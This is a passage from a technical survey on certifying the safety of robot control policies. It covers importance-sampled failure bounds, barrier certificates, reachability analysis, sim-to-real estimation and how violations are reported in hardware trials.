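The Clopper–Pearson limit requires results of 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They draw a share α of the starts from a region where they expect failures and the rest from ρ. Since q is then at least (1 − α)ρ everywhere, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

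p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

A half-and-half mixture is close to the best q in the worked example, because it draws 50.5% of its episodes from hard starts. But after 1,000 episodes, this formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.9%, compared with 0.47% for a random test with one failure in 1,000. The formula's last term causes most of the difference, and the weighted limit becomes tighter only beyond about 200,000 episodes. Importance sampling can therefore give a good estimate long before it gives a tight upper limit, at least with this formula.

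Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million episodes and α = 0.15, the upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a plain count and a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because failures were common enough that the plain count already included thousands of them. The region where the drone was expected to fail also left out some failures, but the method still accounted for these because 85% of the starts came from ρ.

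### Failure counts and failure rates

A raw count from a targeted search can be far from the ordinary failure rate. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot in about 120,000 episodes, using a predictor to place difficult bumps in its path. At least 681 episodes ended in failure, or 57 in 10,000. After weighting to correct for the targeted search, the estimated rate was 3.58 in 10,000, about one sixteenth of the raw rate. Combining the original policy with a specialist for risky situations reduced the estimated rate to 1.47 in 10,000. Failures include getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and collisions, so neither estimate is purely a safety measure.

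This experiment used the same predictor to select situations for training the specialist, to decide when the specialist should take over, and to choose the test conditions. A danger that the predictor missed would therefore be rare in training, would not trigger the specialist, and would seldom appear in the test. Choosing test conditions with a separately trained predictor, or drawing a large share of them by ordinary random sampling, would give better evidence that the policy had improved.

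Some studies report an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², to show how uneven the weights are. For 50 trials on a physical robot arm, He and colleagues report 12.44. The failure estimate may still be more precise than one from 12 ordinary trials. In the worked example, 1,000 episodes from the best q have an effective sample size of about 508, yet they measure the failure rate as precisely as 26,000 ordinary episodes. The standard error of the weighted failures is a more relevant measure, although it can miss rare failures with large weights.

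Weighting also requires knowing ρ. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures of robot-arm policies over eight conditions, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. A range such as 0.05 to 1.2 for friction is enough to find failures, but to calculate a failure rate, testers need to know how often each value occurs where the robot will work. If they record each starting state and its probability under q, they can later reweight the same results for another ρ.

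A search that finds no failures does not by itself put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the policy may fail from starting states the search never tried. In a mixed test, the limit comes from the starts drawn at random from ρ. If 500 of 1,000 starts are drawn this way and all 500 of those episodes are safe, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.6% with 95% confidence, however poor the predictor is.

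## Proofs and certificates that cover a set of starting states

Test episodes cover only the starting states that happened to come up, while a proof can cover starts that nobody has tried. Let I be a set of starting states and f(s) the probability that an episode from s is safe. A proof of safety for the whole set establishes that

f(s) = 1 for every s in I.

Counting safe episodes supports a claim about the average over ρ instead:

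Σ ρ(s) f(s) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first claim doesn't involve ρ, so it still holds if the distribution of starting states changes within I. If a share ε of the new starts lies outside I, at most a share ε of episodes can fail. The second claim gives no such guarantee when the distribution changes, as the braking example showed.

A proof has to assume more about the dynamics than an estimate based on counting safe episodes. It needs a model that gives the next state for every state and action, or at least a set that always contains the next state. Counting needs only independent episodes from the system in question. If that system is a simulator, neither the proof nor the estimate automatically holds for the real machine.

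### How a barrier certificate works

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or negative at the starts and positive at the unsafe states, and the system can never cross from one side to the other. Let F(s) be the state that follows s under the policy. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give three conditions, with λ a constant between 0 and 1:

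1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every start s in I.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. B(F(s)) ≤ λB(s) for every safe state s.

An episode begins with B at or below zero. If B(s) ≤ 0 at one step, the third condition gives B(F(s)) ≤ λB(s) ≤ 0 at the next step. B therefore never becomes positive, so the episode never reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts.

For the braking car, whose policy needs v²/8 metres to stop, one certificate is B = v²/8 − x, the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Both distances shrink by the same amount as the car brakes, so B stays constant and the third condition holds with λ = 1. The certificate covers every starting state from which this policy stops in time.

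For most systems nobody can write down such a function, so researchers train a neural network to serve as B. The conditions have to hold at every state, so training on sampled states is not enough. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a cycle of training the network, running a verifier and retraining if verification fails.

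Their own method computes, for a whole region of states at once, an interval that must contain every value B takes there. If the interval for the unsafe states runs from 0.2 to 1.5, the second condition holds for all of them. If it runs from −0.1 to 1.5, the check is inconclusive, because the interval can be wider than the true range. Training penalises the negative lower bound, and once all such penalties reach zero, the network is proven to be a valid certificate. Their systems run in continuous time, so the third condition instead requires B to be decreasing wherever it equals zero.

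A control barrier function makes a weaker claim. It requires only that some action a satisfy a version of the third condition:

min over a of B(F(s, a)) ≤ βB(s),

where F(s, a) is the state that follows action a and β is a constant between 0 and 1. This shows that a safe action exists, not that the policy will choose it, so engineers add a filter that replaces any action that breaks the condition. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learned functions of this type by reinforcement learning, but they concede that the result has no formal guarantee because the learning error could be of any size. They obtain a guarantee by learning from a controller already known to be safe and tightening the constraints to allow for a bounded error.

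### How reachability analysis finds the safe starts

Instead of checking a set of starts chosen in advance, reachability analysis can work backwards from the unsafe states and find every start that leads to them. Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. Let V_k(s) be the smallest margin over the next k steps. Then

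V₀(s) = g(s) and V_{k+1}(s) = min{g(s), V_k(F(s))}.

After T rounds, the policy stays safe for T steps from exactly those starts with V_T(s) > 0.

Wind or other disturbances, d, can be included if their size has a known limit. The calculation then assumes the worst disturbance at each step. To find out what the best controller could achieve, it also assumes the best action, as in the version that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) use in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*:

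V_{k+1}(s) = min{g(s), max over a of min over d of V_k(F(s, a, d))}.

The states with V_T(s) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. From these states, no controller can prevent failure under worst-case disturbances. The other states form the viability kernel for that horizon and those disturbances.

With a long enough horizon, V for the braking car is x − v²/8 under the policy and x − v²/10 under the best controller. At 8 m/s and 7 m from the wall, the two values are −1 and 0.6. The policy's V is the negative of the certificate above, so reachability analysis would have produced the certificate without anyone guessing it.

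The classical method stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart and pole needs 100 million values, and a drone with 13 state variables needs 10²⁶. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five variables. For larger systems, researchers train a network to approximate V, and Feng and colleagues have done this with up to 80 variables.

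The network rejects safe starts when its estimate is too low and accepts unsafe ones when it is too high. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that standard training penalises both errors equally, so it does nothing extra to prevent the dangerous one, accepting unsafe starts. They instead train the network towards a function slightly lower than the true V, and prove that this function never labels an unsafe state safe. The function is never more than ετ below V, where ε is a margin they choose and τ is the time remaining.

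A trained network only approximates that function. If the network's largest violation of the underlying equation were known, raising the threshold for calling a state safe would restore the guarantee, but checking finitely many states gives only a probabilistic estimate of that violation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to bound the violation over the whole region. The solver either finds a counterexample to a proposed bound or proves that there is none, and the method retrains the network on any counterexamples.

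### Guarantees from sampled starts

When testers cannot prove that a whole set is safe, they can check the claim by running episodes from the set. Lin and Bansal draw N starts at random from the set and count the failures, k. They then calculate, with confidence 1 − β, an upper limit ε on the probability that a new start from the same distribution fails. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit again, but they derive it from scenario optimisation and from conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation solves a design problem using a random sample of its constraints and bounds the probability that a new constraint is violated. Conformal prediction ranks the N tested starts by their smallest safety margin. A new start is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order, so its probability of failing is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1), averaged over all the samples the tester might have drawn.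 Lin and Bansal prove that the high-confidence version of this argument gives the same limit as scenario optimisation.

With no failures, (1 − ε)^N = β, so the number of episodes needed is

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻⁷, this is 16,111 episodes, compared with 2,995 at 95% confidence.

This certificate's limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from, because up to 0.1% of the starts could always fail.

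Lin and Bansal tested a set of starts that a neural network had labelled safe for three simulated cars that have to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. Of the 3,684,118 starts they tested from this set, 731 failed, or about 0.02%. An earlier method, which accepts a set only if no sampled start fails, had certified 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Tolerating some failures raised this to 81% but lowered the safety level to 99.974%. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they could not certify any set at 99.99%. After they retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated episodes, they could certify 19%.

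A finite number of checks can also prove a condition for every state if the functions involved cannot change too quickly. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists this as one of three main approaches, alongside random sampling and exploiting the system's structure. If a function changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and satisfies a condition at some point with 0.1 to spare, the condition holds everywhere within 0.01 of that point. Covering a unit square this way takes about 5,000 grid points, and covering a four-dimensional unit cube takes 100 million.

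### SPoRt: a bound for a policy nobody has run

A sampled guarantee applies only to the policy that was tested, so a policy that is trained further normally has to be tested again. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) use tests of the old policy to bound the new policy's failure rate in advance. They ran the old policy for about 10,000 episodes and obtained an upper limit of 0.9% on its failure rate, with β = 10⁻⁷. A Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.9% at that confidence corresponds to roughly 45 failures.

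They then restrict the new policy so that, in every state, it is at most α times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. The probability of an episode is a product over its steps, so no failing episode can become more than α^T times as likely. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ 0.9% × α^T.

In the experiment, a small simulated robot had 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Running out of time also counted as a failure. With α = 1.12, the bound was 10%, and successful episodes were only 2.1% shorter than under the old policy. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 100% and so guaranteed nothing.

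The actual policies were much safer. When Cloete and colleagues ran each one for 1,000 episodes, the upper limit stayed at about 2.5% across this range of α. The advance bound is tighter than this limit only up to about α = 1.05, but it is available before the new policy has run, which matters if a failure could break the robot.

The bound is much looser for long episodes. Over 1,000 steps, even α = 1.01 multiplies the old limit by about 21,000. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) criticise the bound for this and propose a deterministic alternative, tested in small grid worlds. Their method takes a list of the unsafe actions in each state and computes a range for every parameter of the network. Any policy within those ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state, whatever the starting distribution, but the states of a continuous system can't all be listed.

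Cloete and colleagues' SPoRt bound is an average over ρ, so it does not show which starts are safe. If a new distribution makes some starts up to κ times as likely as they are under ρ, the bound grows by a factor of κ.

### Learned safe sets

RESPO (Ganai et al., 2023) estimates safety for each state by training a network to predict φ(s), the probability of a violation starting from state s. The training uses the network's prediction for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor to make learning stable. With a factor of 0.99, a state from which a violation is certain after 100 steps gets a value of 0.37 instead of 1.

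During training, RESPO uses the estimate to decide where the policy should pursue reward and where it should focus on reducing violations. The main experiments compared rewards and violations. On PointButton, for example, a rival reachability method earned slightly more reward but had more than three times as many violations. These results help evaluate the policy, but they do not show how much of the state space the network considered safe or how often episodes starting in that region failed.

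Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned set directly. Their method, MoViL, begins with K₀, the set of all safe states, and repeatedly removes states from which no action is certain to keep the system in the current set:

K_{k+1} = {s in K_k : some action leads to K_k with probability 1}.

The set K_k contains the states from which some controller can stay safe for k steps, and it shrinks towards the viability kernel as k grows. MoViL approximates these sets from recorded transitions and does not need the equations of motion.

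The test used a simulated car with constant speed and limited steering near a round obstacle. It has only three state variables, so Wang and Zhang could calculate the true kernel on a grid. They compared MoViL with FISOR, which learned from the same 200,000 transitions, and FVI, which knows the dynamics. The last column is calculated from the overlap and the share of safe states rejected:

| Method | Overlap with true kernel | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Share of accepted states that were unsafe |
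|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | about 0.04% |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | about 0.02% |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | about 0% |

These figures imply that MoViL accepted roughly nine tenths of the test states, and that about 4 in 10,000 of those were unsafe. Half of the test positions came from a ring around the obstacle, and the error rate would change with a different distribution. MoViL has the best overlap, but FISOR is the better choice if accepting an unsafe state is much worse than rejecting a safe one.

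"Safe" here means that some controller could avoid the obstacle, so the policy in use might still hit it. In 17 benchmark tasks, MoViL checked each action that a separately trained policy proposed. If the action failed the check, MoViL chose the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost, though that action could also be unsafe. The average cost was below the limit of 10 on every task, but on CarCircle it was about 1.1 per episode, so some episodes contained violations.

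### When the model is wrong

The most serious objection to proofs is that the model may not match the real machine. Suppose a wet road increases the braking car's stopping distance from v²/8 to v²/6 metres. A car travelling at 8 m/s, 9 m from the wall, is still safe according to the old certificate, but it now needs 10.7 m to stop.

Designers can respond by proving safety for a range of models. The certificate v²/6 − x is valid on both roads, but it covers 51.6% of the uniform starts instead of 59.6%. Givens and colleagues prove a similar result for reachability. If a value function V satisfies their condition with margin ε everywhere, it never labels an unsafe state safe when the model's error is at most ε. They measure this error by its effect on how fast the best controller can raise V under the worst disturbance. Designers still have to establish that the real error is at most ε.

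When part of the system is unknown, data can help to certify safety. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns a model of the dynamics, uses conformal prediction to put error ranges around its forecasts, and checks whether the whole range stays safe, so its guarantee is probabilistic. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) obtains a non-probabilistic certificate from noisy recordings, but only for systems whose equations are polynomials. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) assumes the dynamics are known and learns only the distribution of the disturbances from samples.

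A new obstacle can also invalidate a proof, because the second condition fails if the obstacle stands where B is zero or negative. A certificate for one obstacle layout doesn't cover a benchmark that draws a new layout for each episode, unless the layout is part of the state. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle and check that the system cannot cross the barrier when it enters or leaves the box. In tests on four systems with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. The repaired policies received 16.2% less reward on average.

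### Large networks and small certified sets

Many proof methods cannot handle large networks. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) explains that most of them rely heavily on SMT solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with network size.

One response is to make verification part of training, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues do. They report that their method scales well with the number of state variables, but it verifies the certificate network, and a large policy network would still have to be part of the model. Sampling avoids this problem because 16,111 safe episodes support the same limit for a network of any size, but it can't show that a claim holds for every starting state.

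*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a certified set can be nearly as large as the true safe set, although critics also object that certified sets are often much smaller. Its method certifies a state if a learned backup controller can bring the system from there to a small region already known to be safe. For a simple vehicle model, the certified set covered 98.18% of the safe grid points when the backup controller had three seconds to reach that region. The comparison varied only two state variables, at a single speed, so it doesn't show that such coverage is possible for larger systems.

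A certified set can be useful even if it doesn't cover every starting state, because testers can combine it with sampling. Suppose a proof covers 99% of the starts a robot will encounter. Testers can then draw all their episodes from the other 1%. If 299 of these episodes are all safe, the failure rate among those starts is at most 1% with 95% confidence, so the overall rate is at most 0.01%. Without the proof, testers would need 29,956 safe episodes to support the same limit.

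## Trials on physical robots

Testing on a physical robot doesn't depend on a model of its physics. But every episode takes staff time and can damage something, so researchers run far fewer episodes than in simulation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives examples ranging from 25 trials over five tasks to more than 600 episodes. If every episode is safe, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 26% after ten episodes, 14% after 20 and 5.8% after 50.

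### Starts that nobody can repeat exactly

A simulator can restore a starting state exactly, but with a real robot, somebody usually puts the objects back by hand. *CLIFT* (2026) warns that small differences in placement, lighting or wear can change a task's difficulty considerably. In its tests of a humanoid robot, every policy therefore starts from the same five to ten layouts per task.

*Physical AI* describes AutoEval, an automated system that resets the scene with a learned policy and scores each episode with a neural network. It ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing episodes in a day with three human interventions. According to the survey, the reset policy affects the distribution of starting states. For example, if the policy never leaves an object in a corner, no episode starts with one there.

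Episodes on hardware are rarely independent, because those in one session share the same operator, camera position and wear on the robot. Suppose a team runs 50 episodes in five sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.2. The measured rate is then as precise as one from 50/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 18, independent episodes, so an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval for 50 episodes would be too narrow.

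### Emergency stops and broken robots

When an operator stops a robot that seems about to hit something, nobody knows whether it would have avoided the collision. If 50 runs include two collisions and four emergency stops, the violation rate without the operator would have been between 4% and 12%. Researchers should therefore report stops separately from collisions. *Learning to Assist* (2026), which tests robots that work alongside people, separates mistakes that need no reset from failures that require a person to reset the robot. It also counts each time the robot touches a person's outstretched hand during a handover.

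A crash can end the test, which biases the estimated failure rate. Suppose a drone crashes in 5% of flights and its first crash destroys it. Dividing one crash by the number of flights gives 15.8% on average over many tests, about three times the true rate, because an early crash produces a very high estimate. The test can still give a valid upper limit. If the crash comes on flight 20, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 14.6%, the same as for 19 safe flights. Repairing the drone and continuing gives more data, but the repaired drone may fly differently.

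### A humanoid and a small drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a Crazyflie, a small drone. Their constraint, the shifted cost described earlier, aims to keep the probability of any violation in an episode below δ:

| Task | Safe set | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, tilted at most 20° sideways and 29° forwards or backwards, with its centre of pressure within the area spanned by the feet | 10% |
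| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 10% |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% |

Simulated episodes lasted ten seconds. To prepare the policies for real conditions, Mestres and colleagues varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors for the humanoid. For the drone, they varied drag, thrust, delays and the number of obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

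Mestres and colleagues compared methods in simulation with five training seeds, measuring the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. Their method had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO. On the squatting task it was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well on that task when the penalty was weighted correctly, but the correct weight varied greatly between tasks. For the drone, PPO already included safety penalties, and raising them made training unstable. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer. All these violation rates come from training curves, not from separate tests of the finished policies.

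There is much less evidence from hardware. Mestres and colleagues say that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and they provide videos. They don't report the number of hardware runs or violations, or the distribution of starting states. The runs show that the policies can work on real robots, but they aren't enough to estimate how often the policies stay safe.

Counting the episodes with violations would not have taken long. At 95% confidence, 29 episodes without a violation would support a failure rate below 10%, and 59 a rate below 5%. That is about five minutes of running time for each humanoid task and ten minutes for the drone, not counting resets. The harder part may be measuring body height and centre of pressure accurately enough to detect every violation.

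The theory cannot replace this count. Mestres and colleagues prove that safety violations stay limited during training if each update uses enough episodes and small enough steps, but they acknowledge that their experiments met neither condition. The required number of episodes grows with the number of network parameters, and the squatting network has more than 160,000. Even if every component of the estimated gradient lay between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% error probability would require about 590 million episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for about half a second each.

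The theorem also allows for bias in the estimates, but Mestres and colleagues have no tight bound on that bias. The theorem only partly covers their crawling task because they tightened the height limit during training. Discounting also makes the bound on the violation probability useless for the drone, as it did for the humanoid. With 1,000 steps per episode, the bound is about 115, far above the maximum possible probability of 1.

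### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but they can be badly wrong. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use simulation without assuming that it is accurate. Their method has four steps:

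1. Draw n + N scenes from the distribution of interest, including objects and starting positions, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every simulated scene, and run the real robot in n of the scenes, chosen at random.
3. In those n scenes, subtract the simulated score, fᵢ, from the real score, Yᵢ. The average difference is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the average simulated score over all the scenes.

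The estimate is therefore

(1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum covers all the scenes and the second covers only the n paired ones.

Suppose the simulator predicts a violation in 2% of 10,000 scenes. In the 100 scenes that also have a real trial, it predicts three violations and the real robot has five. The difference between those two rates is added as a correction, so the estimate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%. This is lower than the 5% from real trials alone because the simulator's higher predicted rate in the 100 scenes suggests they were harder than average. If the simulator had predicted no violations anywhere, the estimate would be 5%. An inaccurate simulator doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction removes its average error.

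The simplest way to get a 90% confidence interval is to calculate a 91% interval for the correction and a 99% interval for the simulated average, then add the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. The result is a 90% interval because the error probabilities, 9% and 1%, add up to 10%. Badithela and colleagues' main method combines the real and simulated scores first and calculates a single interval, which is usually narrower. Both methods are valid for small samples and need only the highest and lowest possible scores. Running more simulations narrows the interval only up to a point, because the correction still depends on n real trials.

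Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. Each test used 60 paired trials:

| Policy and starts | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
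| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, adding simulation narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.160, so the 60 paired trials gave about the same precision as 80 real trials alone. Each trial's score was the average of the robot's scores from five starting positions for one object, so the 60 trials required 300 attempts.

Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the last row, the policy nearly always succeeded and the simulator could not predict the few failures, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise.

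This is a serious limitation for safety tests, where violations should be rare. If each trial scores 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the correction reduces the variance only when more than about half of the simulated violations also occur in the matching real trials. Suppose the real and simulated violation rates are both 5%. If 4% of scenes have a violation in both the real and simulated trials, the variance falls from 0.0475 to 0.02. If only 2% do, it rises to 0.06, even though the simulator predicts the overall rate correctly.

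The guarantee also requires the extra simulated scenes to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of their simulated objects from a separate collection. In the second test, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The extra objects may have been harder, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the error this would cause.

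### Completing the task while breaking a rule

Most of the studies in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* measure task success, which can be high even when violations are frequent. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot arm can reach its goal by passing through a pillar. Policies that collide in 80% of episodes still have success rates near 100%.

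*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter that changes a robot arm's actions to avoid collisions. The filter cut the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success barely changed, from 62.9% to 61.4%. The share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. Without the filter, more than half of the successful episodes therefore included a collision.

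The same pattern appeared on a real robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026). With a safety filter, the robot completed its task in 61.1% of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the filter, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. Assuming 18 episodes again, it succeeded in 11 and collided in five. The share of episodes in which it succeeded without colliding could therefore be from 33% to 61%, depending on how many collisions happened in successful runs.

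*MANIGUARD* (2026) divides episodes into four groups by whether the task succeeded and whether a violation occurred. It also reports how often the robot never engaged with the task, because a robot that stands still can look safe.

### Violation counts from real robots

With the safety filter, there were no collisions in 18 episodes, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the collision rate at 15.3%. Without it, there were five in 18, and the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 9.7% to 53.5%. If the filter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't show that collisions are rare when the filter is on.

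Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, counted unsafe events while a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector. These included excessive force and entering forbidden areas above a circuit board. Their method switches to a backup policy when a network predicts danger or its prediction is too uncertain. Over three training sessions of three hours each, the method averaged 15 unsafe events per session (standard deviation 4). A version with a simpler danger predictor averaged 35 (standard deviation 3).

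These standard deviations describe the spread between sessions and are not confidence intervals. With three sessions per method, and assuming the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages are about 5 to 25 and 28 to 42, so the difference is probably real.

But the counts don't give a safety rate for the finished policies. Shithil and Liu ran each final policy for 50 more episodes and reported only how often it completed the task. If they had also found no unsafe events in those 150 episodes, the upper limit on the three policies' average failure rate would have been 2%.

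### What hardware papers leave out

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, of which 89 included experiments on real robots. Nineteen of those 89 give no trial count. In the 39 that give the number of trials per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10.

Definitions of success also differ too much to compare results between papers. One paper requires the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. In a third, the policy determines when the attempt ends, and the researchers measure the error at that point. Safety rates would not be comparable either if one laboratory counted any contact as a violation and another counted only contact above a certain force.

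*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) examined 185 claims about reusing data, models or skills in robot learning. Of these, 145 had a well-controlled comparison, but only 15 of the 185 also came with the number of trials or training seeds and a measure of how much the results varied. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied a reporting checklist to published work on a robot arm. It found success rates, but no figures for resets or robot time and no systematic record of why runs failed.

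Software can prevent some of these omissions. *RoboFACTS* (2026) checks whether each hardware trial met its declared conditions and sets aside those that did not. This is useful when someone has put an obstacle in the wrong place, but it could hide failures if the robot knocked the obstacle over. Researchers should therefore check the starting conditions before the policy runs, and count every episode after that, including those that end in an emergency stop.
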